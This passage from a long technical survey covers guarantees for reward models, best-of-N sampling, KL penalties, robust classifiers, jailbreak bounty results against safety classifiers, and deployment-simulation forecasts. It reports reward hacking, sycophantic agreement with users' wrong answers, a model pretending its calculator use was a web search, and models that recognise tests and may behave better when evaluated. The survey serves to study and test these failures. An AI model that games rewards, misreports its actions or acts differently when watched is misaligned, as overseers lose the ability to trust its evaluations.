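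(c/γ) · √((d + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here c is a constant that the proof leaves unspecified, and γ is the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve at the largest allowed score difference. When one answer almost always wins, the slope is close to zero and the choices provide little information about how much better that answer is. 1/γ is about 9.5 if differences can reach 2 points and about 22,000 if they can reach 10.

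With 100,000 comparisons, a limit of 2 points and c = 1, the bound for the 8,192-feature linear layer from the section on training data is about 2.7 points, so it's useless. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 74 million comparisons. For rewards that are not linear in the parameters, such as those of a fully trained network, the bound has an extra term that more data does not remove. Zhu and colleagues leave finding a bound without this term as an open problem.

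They also consider people who rank several answers at once. The developer can fit the reward model to the whole ranking or split the ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Both methods converge to the true weights, but fitting to the whole ranking is more precise in large samples.

Some developers have numerical ratings instead of choices, and can fit either the ratings or the differences between ratings of answers to the same prompt. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare the two in *Pointwise or Pairwise*. They assume that the reward is the sum of a function in a known class H and an arbitrary amount that depends only on the prompt. Raters might, for example, give higher marks to every answer to an easy question. The amount that depends on the prompt can't affect which answer is best, and taking differences removes it.

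Suppose H has 2^20 functions, functions and ratings lie between −1 and 1, the rating noise has variance 0.25, and the data consist of 10,000 prompts with four rated answers each. At 95% confidence, the bounds for both methods on the mean squared error, after subtracting each prompt's average, include a term of about 0.046. The bound for fitting ratings directly also adds twice the smallest mean squared error that any function in H achieves. If the prompt-dependent amounts make that smallest error 0.05, the bound rises from 0.046 to about 0.15, and more data doesn't lower the added term.

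More answers per prompt help only up to a point, because part of each bound shrinks only with the number of prompts. For linear classes, neither method is always better. Differences remove the bias from the prompt, but they can be noisier when answers to the same prompt have similar features. Lee and colleagues report the same trade-off in experiments on toy problems and language-model tasks. Their bounds cover only the error, so deriving a regret bound from them still requires coverage.

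### One unlucky comparison

Zhu and colleagues show how a reward model with a small error can lead to a bad policy, using an example with one prompt and four possible answers. Each answer has two features that matter, and their true weights are −1 for the first and 0.1 for the second. All but one of the comparisons are between answers 1 and 2, and the remaining one is between answers 2 and 3.

| Answer | Features | True reward | Learned reward if answer 2 beats answer 3 |
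|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | −0.9 | about 1.5 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | −1.0 | about 1.4 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0, 1 | 0.1 | about 0.1 |

Answers 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so thousands of comparisons between them determine its weight precisely. Only the single comparison between answers 2 and 3 gives information about the first feature. Answer 3 is better, but the Bradley–Terry formula gives answer 2 a 27% chance of winning. If answer 2 wins, maximum likelihood makes the first weight as large as the limit allows. The learned reward then favours answer 1, whose true reward is one point below that of answer 4.

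This happens 27% of the time, however many comparisons the developer collects in these proportions. With 10,000 comparisons, the reward model would correctly order 99.99% of pairs from the same source, since it is wrong only about the rare pair.

Zhu and colleagues fix this with pessimism. The developer keeps every set of weights consistent with the data at confidence 1 − δ, computes each policy's average reward under the set least favourable to it, and picks the policy with the highest lower limit. As long as the true weights are among those kept, the lower limits of answers 1 and 2 are at most their true rewards, −0.9 and −1.0. Answer 3 scores exactly zero under any weights, so the developer picks answer 3 or answer 4 and loses at most 0.1. The choice becomes answer 4 once there are enough data to show that the second weight is positive, which takes more than a thousand comparisons because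 that weight is only 0.1.

Pessimism removes the trained policy from the bound on regret. A policy that the reward model overrates can win only if even its lower limit is high, and that limit is never above its true reward. The loss therefore depends only on how uncertain the best policy's reward is:

regret ≤ constant × error × coverage of the best policy

In this theorem, coverage depends on features instead of individual answers. The data contain no comparisons involving answer 4, so its density ratio is infinite, but the comparisons between answers 1 and 2 cover its only feature. The theorem also holds with any other policy in place of the best one, so it guarantees that the learned policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. No method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

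Computing the lower limit requires a set of plausible rewards, and nobody has a practical way to find that set for a large neural network. A common substitute is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. *Helping or Herding?*, by Eisenstein and colleagues, shows that such ensembles reduce reward hacking (the exploitation of reward-model errors) but do not eliminate it. This fits the earlier finding that models tend to make the same mistakes.

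### Best-of-N

With best-of-N sampling, the density ratio relative to the original model never exceeds N. The system can return an answer only if it appears among the N samples, which is at most N times as likely as generating it in one attempt. The coverage coefficient is therefore at most √N.

A developer can use this limit to work out in advance how accurate the reward model must be. To keep the chance of returning an overrated answer below 1% with N = 16, it is enough that fewer than 0.0625% of the original model's answers are overrated. By the 3/n rule, a developer can conclude this with 95% confidence if none of 4,800 randomly sampled answers is overrated. For N = 1,000, the developer would need 300,000 answers.

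Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, derive a bound on regret in which the original model does not have to be the source of the best answer with any particular frequency, though the bound gets worse if it rarely is. For rewards between 0 and 1,

regret ≤ E(√A + √B) + √(2 ln(1 + (A − 1)/N))

where E is the largest error on any answer, 1/A is the probability that the original model gives an answer with the highest learned score, and 1/B is the probability that it gives one with the highest true reward. They assume that rewards have an upper limit and that some answer reaches it. The last term shrinks as N grows, but the first does not. In the example with 0.1% overrated answers, E is 1 and A is 1,000, so the bound is above 30 on a scale from 0 to 1. A single badly overrated answer is enough to make E equal 1.

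They also study a softer version that picks among the N answers at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(score/T) for some temperature T. The density ratio is then at most

N / (1 + (N − 1) · exp(−1/T))

For N = 1,000 and T = ⅓, this is about 20. The system returns an overrated answer at most 2% of the time, compared with 63% when it always picks the highest-scoring answer. But the limit also applies to good answers, so an excellent answer that the original model gives once in a thousand attempts has at most a 2% chance of being returned.

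To test this, Aminian and colleagues generated answers with a small open model, OLMo 2 1B, and used another language model to judge their true reward. With a weak reward model, results got worse at large N, and softer selection reduced the decline. The judge can also be wrong, so the experiment measures agreement with that judge.

### What a KL penalty does

Most reinforcement learning on reward models includes a penalty for moving away from the original policy. Training maximises the policy's average score minus β times its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original. The exact solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

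Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* that if scores lie between 0 and R, no answer's probability can change by more than a factor of exp(R/β). The table applies this to the earlier example, with a score of 1 for the overrated answers and 0 for the rest.

| Penalty weight β | Limit on the density ratio | Share of overrated answers after training |
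|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.73% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 490 million | over 99.9% |

A strong penalty keeps the reward model's guarantee nearly intact, but the policy then hardly changes. The penalty holds back overrated answers and good ones equally, because it doesn't depend on their true quality. The limit also depends on the range of scores, which the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't restrict. A 10-point lead at a penalty strength of β = 1 has the same effect as a 1-point lead at β = 0.1.

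In practice, developers estimate the penalty from sampled answers, using the logarithm of the density ratio of each one. A few answers have extreme values, which make the estimate unstable, so many developers clip each logarithm to between −τ and τ. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the gap between the objective that a developer measures this way and the true one. For n prompts with K sampled answers each and rewards between 0 and 1, the gap is at most the sum of three terms:

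- a sampling error of (1 + 2βτ) · (√(ln(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(ln(4/δ)/(2nK)))
- a reward error of C times the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution
- a clipping error of β times the average amount by which clipping changes the logarithm

With 10,000 prompts, four answers each, β = 0.05, τ = 10 and δ = 0.05, the sampling error is about 0.044. More prompts reduce the sampling error but not the reward error, because the reward model scores the new answers with the same mistakes. If C is 10 and the root-mean-square error is 0.1, the reward error is 1, which is the whole range of the reward.

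This bound applies to a policy fixed before the developer draws the prompts. Using the same prompts to choose among M saved versions of the policy adds ln M to the logarithms in the sampling error, much as it does for classifiers. Tang and colleagues also derive a rule for setting τ, which clips about 4.4% of the answers in this example. The results are theoretical, and the paper's main text reports no experiments.

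They acknowledge that usually nobody can observe the reward model's error in this sense. That error includes a constant for each prompt, which comparisons don't determine. The constant cancels out when two policies answer the same prompts, so the theorem requires more than is needed to choose between policies.

### Can anyone measure coverage?

A developer with access to both models can compute an answer's density ratio by multiplying its token probabilities under each model and dividing one product by the other. The average logarithm of this ratio over the policy's answers estimates the KL divergence. By Jensen's inequality, C is at least exp(KL/2). If the reward model's training answers came from the original model and the policy's KL divergence from it is 5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), C is at least 12. At 10 nats, C is at least 148, and the root-mean-square error would have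 to be below 0.0007 to keep the reward error under 0.1.

An upper limit on C is much harder to obtain. Suppose the policy gives a certain answer once in 100,000 attempts, and the original model gives it once in 10^15. This answer alone raises C to about 316 but adds almost nothing to the KL divergence. A sample of 10,000 answers has a 90% chance of missing it, and C would then look close to 1.

Such an answer is too rare to matter much for the average reward, so the developer can set it aside and use a bound like the combined one in the previous section. If errors are at most 1, then for any number k,

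average error under the policy ≤ k × average error under the original model + share of the policy's answers with a density ratio above k

Samples are enough to estimate that share, but k has to be large when the policy has moved far. If it has moved 10 nats away, a typical ratio is around 22,000, so k would have to be at least that large and the original error far below 1 in 22,000.

Developers often lack the data even for this. Training answers for reward models usually come from a mixture of language models, and the answer probabilities may be unavailable for some of them. The prompts used to train the reward model can also differ from those the policy receives in use. Tang and colleagues split C into a factor for prompts and a factor for answers, but nobody knows the probability of a prompt in either setting.

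If the true reward is linear in known features, coverage is easy to compute, because it depends only on the average features of the policy's answers and the feature differences between the two answers in each compared pair. The developer would then have to assume that a fixed set of features captures everything that makes an answer good, even for answers unlike any in the data.

### Labels on the policy's own answers

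Collecting new labels on the policy's answers improves coverage directly, because it adds those answers to the reward model's training data. Many developers do this in rounds, training a policy, labelling a sample of its answers, updating the reward model and then training the policy again.

Huang and colleagues give this practice some support by proving that, under a KL penalty, a policy nearly as good as the best one also covers the best one. Without a penalty, this can fail. If two answers have almost the same reward, a policy that always gives the slightly worse one has almost no regret, but data from it contain no examples of the better one. With a penalty, no policy close to the best can give any answer zero probability. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a regret of 0.01, their bound on C² is about 2.2 when β = 0.5 but about 49 million when β = 0.1, so the result is useful only for strong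 penalties.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ask which answers a developer should label before training. They start with a cheap judge, such as a language model with written criteria, and use a limited number of expert labels to correct it. If training reaches the exact optimum for the corrected judge, they prove that

regret ≤ (1/(2β)) × M × V

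Regret here includes the KL penalty. V is the variance of the corrected judge's error over the distribution from which the developer draws answers to label. M is the largest ratio of a policy's density to that distribution's density, across all policies optimised for the corrected judge, the true reward or a mixture of the two.

Changing which answers are labelled does not lower this bound by itself. In the example with β = 0.1, labelling the original model's answers gives M of about 1,000 and V of about 0.001. If half of the labelled answers are overrated, M falls to about 2, but V rises to 0.25 until the developer corrects the judge. The labels now reveal the judge's mistakes, and correcting them can bring V close to zero.

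Nobody knows in advance which answers the judge overrates. Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that both the true reward and the corrected judge are within a certain distance of the current judge, though they say this usually can't be verified. For each answer, they take the highest probability that any policy optimised for a reward in that range would give it. Rescaling these values gives the "envelope" distribution, which has the lowest worst-case M. To sample from it, the developer trains a policy on the current judge, generates answers from it and keeps the less probable ones more often.

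When mistakes are rare, sampling from the envelope can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose 100 distinct overrated answers together make up 0.1% of the original model's output, and each label corrects only the answer it belongs to. By their theorem, about 1,500 labels from the envelope are enough to correct all 100 with 95% probability. About 71,000 labels from the original model would very likely leave some uncorrected, and strong optimisation would then push the policy towards those answers. A real language model can phrase the same mistake in far more than 100 ways, so the correction has to generalise from labelled answers to similar ones, which the theorem does not cover.

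Two experiments compare the envelope with labels on the original model's answers. In one, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations, and a larger model, the judge, scored them for completeness. The judge rewarded notes that included vital signs, even invented ones. A third model, GPT-5.6 Terra, stood in for expert physicians. Another model then rewrote the judge's criteria using eight labelled notes.

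| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality according to the stand-in expert |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labels on the original model's notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labels on envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The envelope prevented the damage, but training on the corrected judge hardly improved quality over the untrained model. The results are averages over three training seeds, and no physician reviewed the notes.

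In the other experiment, a model chose between the right answer to a trivia question and a wrong answer that the user had endorsed. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time. Optimising for a judge that rewarded agreement with the user raised this to 37.7%. After 256 labels on the original model's answers, the error rate was still above 33%, while 256 envelope labels brought it down to 2.1%. There were only 116 possible answers, so someone could have labelled them all. The experiment isolates the effect of where the labels come from, but it doesn't show how well the method works on open-ended text.

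Developers also find overrated answers when they work in rounds, labelling answers from the policy trained on the current judge. But Dandapanthula and colleagues find that this works less well when the judge overrates some bad answers more than others. The policy concentrates on the most overrated answers, so labelling corrects the judge's ratings of those, and developers don't find the rest until the next round of training.

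To get a guarantee for one finished policy without relying on coverage, a developer can have people rate a random sample of its answers, as in an ordinary held-out test. But the guarantee applies only to that policy, and any further training against the reward model changes its answers again.

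## Can anything be guaranteed against inputs chosen to defeat a classifier?

A developer can get a guarantee against an attacker if someone can specify every change the attacker may make to an input. Two proofs from 2026 show that such a guarantee can take at most a constant factor more data than an ordinary one. But attackers can reword a request in ways nobody has specified, and no published method guarantees that a large safety classifier will catch every rewording. Developers instead rely on tests in which people try to break the classifier, and the results show how hard it was for those people to break.

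### Rare misses and certain success

The earlier sections describe average-case guarantees, which limit the share of errors among randomly drawn inputs. A worst-case guarantee rules out any error within a given set of inputs, such as every rewording of a request.

Suppose there are 10,000 ways to word each harmful request, and a classifier misses one wording of each. Its miss rate on randomly worded requests is 0.01%, and a test on 3,000 of them would probably find no misses. But an attacker who knows the missed wording succeeds every time. Finding it by trying wordings at random takes about 5,000 attempts on average, and the attacker can then share it with others.

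Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, measures this weakness with the robust error. Let U(x) be the set of allowed variants of an input x. For a classifier h and a random input x with correct label y,

robust error = Pr[ h(z) ≠ y for at least one z in U(x) ]

In the example, the ordinary miss rate is 0.01% and the robust miss rate is 100%. Robust error takes the worst case over the variants of each input, then averages over inputs. Even if robust error is 0.1%, an attacker who can choose both the request and its wording may be able to pick one of the few requests on which the classifier fails.

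### Learning against a known set of changes

For a finite class of classifiers, the counting argument from the first section still works if the developer counts an example as a mistake whenever the classifier mislabels any of its allowed variants. For the twenty detectors, 1,686 examples are again enough for a robust error of at most 1% with 95% confidence. This assumes that some combination of detectors labels every variant correctly, and that the developer can check all the variants of each example.

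Guarantees are harder to get for infinite classes of classifiers. In ordinary learning, if a class has finite VC dimension and contains a perfect classifier, the developer can pick any member that fits a large enough sample. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, describe a class of VC dimension 1 for which no method that returns a member of the class, including this one, is guaranteed to work against adversarially chosen inputs.

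The construction starts, roughly, with 3m harmful requests. Each classifier catches every variant of 2m of them but misses one variant of each of the other m, and no two classifiers miss the same variant. Traffic consists of the 2m requests for which one particular classifier, the target, catches every variant. A sample of m examples contains at most half of these requests and does not reveal which of the unseen ones also occur in traffic. The developer has to pick a classifier that misses a variant of m requests, and on average such requests make up at least a quarter of the traffic. The full class combines such collections for every m, so no sample size is enough.

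A majority vote among three of these classifiers solves the problem, because at most one of them is wrong about any given variant. The vote is not in the class, which is why the paper's title includes "only improperly".

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, and Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, independently turned voting into a nearly optimal method. Hanneke and Shaeiri take random subsets of the sample, keeping each example with probability ½. For each subset, they fit a classifier that correctly labels every variant of the subset's examples, and the classifiers then vote. An attacker may be able to fool each classifier separately with a different variant, but fooling the vote requires a single variant that fools at least half of them. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that such a variant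 exists for only a few inputs.

If the class contains a classifier with no robust errors, the required sample size is proportional to

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where d is the VC dimension. Ordinary learning needs the same amount of data up to a constant, and the formula holds whatever changes U allows. As recently as February 2025, *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) described the known bounds as exponential in d.

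The constant can be large, however. In Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof, the average robust error is at most about 60d/m for m examples. With d = 20, getting this bound down to 1% takes 120,000 examples. If no classifier in the class is perfect, the number of examples needed grows with 1/ε², as in ordinary agnostic learning.

Montasser's method can also require a lot of computation, because the number of fits it needs is proportional to another measure of the class, the dual VC dimension. This dimension is about d for linear rules, but for some classes it is as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, or about 2.1 million for d = 20. Montasser also proves that any method that learns only through such fits can fail if it uses fewer than that, however many examples it has.

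Each fit has to be correct on every variant of every example in its subset. For neural networks, developers can only approximate this with adversarial training, which repeatedly looks for variants the network gets wrong and trains on them. Networks trained this way often do much better on variants of their training examples than on variants of new ones. Montasser's 2023 thesis puts the best robust accuracy at about 66% on one standard image benchmark and about 38% on another.

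### Which rewordings count?

These theorems require the developer to know U(x). For images, a common choice is to let every pixel change by an amount too small to see. *Beyond Red-Teaming* points out that text has no equivalent. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while translating the sentence into Finnish changes nearly every word and preserves the meaning.

A guarantee that covers only a narrow set of inputs leaves the attacker other options. If each word in a 20-word request can be kept or replaced with one of four synonyms, there are 5^20 versions, or about 95 trillion. A proof that a classifier catches all of them would still not apply to a Finnish translation of the request.

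A broad set of allowed variants can make robust classification impossible. If an attacker may replace any three words, a harmful request and a harmless one may share a variant, and no classifier can label that variant correctly for both. If every text is a variant of every other, only a classifier that gives all texts the same label can be robust. A developer wants the set to contain all texts that ask for the same thing, but deciding which texts belong to it may be as hard as deciding which texts are harmful.

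Montasser's thesis also considers learners that don't know U but can use an attack procedure, which finds a mislabelled variant whenever one exists. Nobody has such a procedure for text. Red-teamers can show that a classifier fails, but failures may still exist when they find none. PQ learning, described two sections earlier, needs no list of changes because it abstains on unfamiliar inputs, but it is not yet practical for large classifiers.

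### Boxes around known harmful prompts

*Beyond Red-Teaming* works inside the classifier, so it does not need to define variants of a text. A transformer turns each text into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and the final layer computes the score from those numbers. The researchers collected the representations of 10,000 harmful exchanges from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic text, drew a box around them, and checked whether every point in the box scores above the threshold.

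This check is exact and fast. The final layer multiplies each number xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds a constant b, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. If the box limits xᵢ to between lᵢ and uᵢ, the lowest possible sum is

Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

This sum occurs at one corner of the box. If that corner scores above the threshold, so does every other point in the box.

The researchers applied the method to three classifiers they had trained, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They tried a single box around all the representations and several smaller boxes around clusters of them. They also tried two thresholds, an "optimal" one that balances misses against false alarms and a "pessimistic" one low enough to catch all 100 harmful examples in a separate test set. Every configuration contained a failure point, meaning a point in a supposedly harmful region that the classifier would label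 harmless.

For the single boxes, this result was certain in advance, because each box encloses all 10,000 harmful exchanges and every classifier misses some of them. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, below their lowest thresholds of 0.13, 0.15 and 0.80. Running the classifiers on the 10,000 exchanges reveals the same failures. Some of these may also be labelling problems. In one of the two examples the paper prints, the prompt is a list of sexist remarks but the reply is harmless.

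The smaller boxes can leave out exchanges that don't fit any cluster, so their failure points may not correspond to any real text. At the worst corner, every number takes its least favourable value at once. If the 4,096 numbers in Llama's representation varied independently and uniformly between their limits and had weights of equal size, the weighted sum at that corner would be about 111 standard deviations below the average. The researchers can't turn a representation back into text, so they can't check whether any text produces such a point.

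Even if a box had passed, the guarantee would have covered only texts whose representations fall inside it. For Llama, the single box contained 23% of new harmful examples, and the smaller boxes at most 28%. An attacker would look for texts outside the boxes. The proof also starts at the final layer, so it doesn't limit what earlier layers do with a reworded request.

### Probabilities from a fitted shape

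The researchers also modeled the harmful representations as a Gaussian mixture, a combination of bell-shaped clouds. The final layer's sums for each cloud follow a bell curve, so the share of the mixture that scores above the threshold is easy to compute. The table compares this share, called "certified coverage", with the results on the test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples.

| Classifier and threshold | Certified coverage | Harmful examples caught | Harmless examples flagged |
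|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, optimal | 90% | 85 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| GPT-2, pessimistic | 98% | 100 of 100 | 83 of 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | 80% | 100 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| BERT, optimal | 55% | 86 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| BERT, pessimistic | 100% | 100 of 100 | 59 of 100 |

The certified coverage is exact for the mixture, but the mixture seems to be a poor model of harmful text for Llama. It implies that 20% of harmful examples score below Llama's threshold, yet the threshold caught all 100 harmful test examples. If the 20% figure were right, a random sample would give this result with a probability of about 1 in 5 billion. Either the mixture is badly wrong about Llama or the test examples were very unrepresentative. The paper acknowledges that Llama's mixture ignores correlations between the numbers, because fitting them would have taken far more data.

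BERT's 100% doesn't mean the classifier catches everything either, since at least one of the 10,000 harmful exchanges scored below its pessimistic threshold. Counting how many of those exchanges score above the threshold would estimate the same share without assuming any shape for the distribution of scores. Both methods give an average-case figure, so neither rules out a wording that always gets through.

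### Refusal rates and red-team results

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published both average-case and adversarial evidence about its safety classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers trained on examples that a language model generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The classifiers check prompts and answers for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

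To measure the effect on ordinary users, Sharma and colleagues ran one version of the classifiers on 5,000 randomly sampled conversations. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. If the classifiers only add refusals, a 95% interval for the increase is about 0.2 to 0.6 points. This is an ordinary held-out estimate, and it holds for traffic like the sample.

To measure resistance to attack, Sharma and colleagues offered rewards of up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a way of prompting that gets a model to answer nearly all harmful questions in some area. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying. None of their 113 reports showed the model answering all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. However, the participants attacked an earlier prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The researchers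 tested the more usable version, which has the refusal rate of 0.38 points, on automatically generated attacks instead, and it blocked over 95% of them.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report both kinds of evidence for a newer system. The system flagged 0.05% of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025, so false alarms were at most that share.

For the adversarial evidence, Cunningham and colleagues counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight harmful questions.

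| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The last column measures how much searching it took to find each vulnerability, not an error rate. As in the attack campaigns discussed earlier, the queries are not independent draws from any distribution. Attackers can also reuse a vulnerability. The one in the production version took 30 hours to find, but someone who already knows it doesn't have to repeat the search. The rate of 0.005 per thousand therefore gives no upper limit on how often a determined attacker will succeed, or on how many vulnerabilities remain.

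The rates are also weak evidence for ranking the systems. Suppose vulnerabilities turned up at random and at the same rate in the production version and the previous generation. There would still be about a 15% chance that at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities would be in the production version, because it received far fewer queries. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the test questions and rewards changed between some of the tests.

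Results also depend on who searches for jailbreaks. No participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the system with two classifiers in sequence. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find some, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's result would therefore have been a poor prediction of what these experts could do.

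Such tests can still justify deploying a classifier, since some people will not complete an attack that takes an expert many hours. They can also reveal failures outside the classifier. Sharma and colleagues found that one apparent universal jailbreak had exploited an error in the surrounding software, which no bound on the classifier's error would have covered.

### A limit on external filters

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove under cryptographic assumptions that, for some language models, no efficient filter outside the model can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They built those models for the proof and acknowledge that the models' behaviour may be contrived. The theorem therefore rules out an efficient filtering method that works for every model, but it doesn't show that filters must fail for the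 models now in use.

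## Do test samples resemble deployment, and can later checks renew the guarantee?

A developer can get a test sample that closely resembles deployment by replaying recent conversations, but when OpenAI tried this, one of its forecasts was still wrong by a factor of 21. After release, a developer can renew a guarantee by labelling a random sample of live traffic. With the right statistical methods, these checks stay valid however often someone looks at the results, but they detect a fault only after it has done some harm.

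### From 95% to 34%

In a medical trial, test results differed greatly from results in use. Language models named the right condition in 95% of cases when given complete descriptions written by doctors. When people consulted the models in conversation, the figure was 34%, no better than for people without a model. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, broke down this 61-point drop by changing one condition at a time. Using patients' own descriptions lowered accuracy to 83%, and spreading them over a conversation lowered it further to 64%. They attribute the remaining 30 points to how people used the answers.

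A more realistic test could have revealed the first 31 points, because they come from the inputs, but no test of the model alone could have revealed the last 30. For a safety classifier, the equivalent of those 30 points comes from what reviewers do with the items it flags.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's attempt to make test inputs realistic. They take users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next answer. A language-model grader then checks each answer for misbehaviour, and the share it flags is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. Once the model is released, the same grader checks its answers to real users to test the forecast.

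The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The grader looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as hateful content, help with violent crime and lying about the results of a tool. The sample excluded business customers' conversations, API traffic and conversations with attachments, so the results may not apply to them. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had improved the simulation after the model's release. The forecasts for earlier models are retrospective.

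They compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One tests the new model on "challenging prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The other assumes every rate will stay the same as in the last release.

| What the forecast had to get right | Simulation | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of changes of at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (92%) | Challenging prompts: 7 of 13 (54%) |
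| Direction of all changes in the same categories | 20 of 27 | Challenging prompts: 16 of 27 |
| GPT-5.4 rates, number of categories with the better forecast | 6 of 9 | Challenging prompts: 3 of 9 |
| GPT-5.4 rates, number of categories with the better forecast | 11 of 20 | Last release's rates: 9 of 20 |

The gap between 92% and 54% is partly due to one category, extremism. No model failed any of the challenging prompts in that category, so these prompts predicted no change three times and were wrong each time. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10. Still, a test that every model passes is no use for predicting change, and the simulation avoids this problem by using ordinary traffic.

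Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so any method that can tell common ones from rare ones will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating the previous release's rates.

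Overall, the simulation predicted the new release's rates no better than the last release's rates did, on the measure Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance. Many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the old rates were often close. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's prediction was closer than the old rate in 8 of 11 categories. Developers most need to know about these changes, but nobody knows before release which categories will have them.

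The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. Using the last release's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

### Changed prompts and an unfaithful environment

A forecast can be wrong because users send the new model different prompts or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the model's working conditions. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation on conversations from its own deployment. Comparing this result with the original forecast shows the effect of the changed prompts, and comparing it with the real rate shows the effect of the simulated environment.

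The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated answers differently from the production system. They have since corrected that software.

Tool use is harder to test realistically because an agent that edits files or sends network requests depends on the state of other systems, and a developer can't run an untested model on live systems to see whether it causes damage. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated run and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6%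 when the simulator lacked these aids. The first rate is close to the 50% expected from guessing, though a different judge might do better.

Misbehaviour rates also changed from week to week. In the typical category, they varied more within a release than between consecutive releases, partly because OpenAI adjusted the system while it was in use. A Clopper–Pearson interval from one week's traffic accounts for sampling error but not for such changes, so it may not contain the next week's rate.

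Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's traffic, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

### Models that recognise tests

Realistic inputs also help because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own conversations and tests and asked it to identify the tests. It identified 98.9% to 100% of the records in each group of traditional tests, and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" often revealed that a record was a test.

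They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested. Such statements appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from traditional alignment tests, which look for deception and cheating, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. The rates in simulated deployment were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations on all the measures they used.

More recent models may make this problem worse. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found little misbehaviour in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the AI publication Transformer reported in September 2026. But Astra was also more aware of being tested, so Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI also simulated Astra's deployment on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according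 to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. This is better evidence than a traditional test only if Astra can't recognise the simulation, and the result for GPT-5.2 doesn't establish that.

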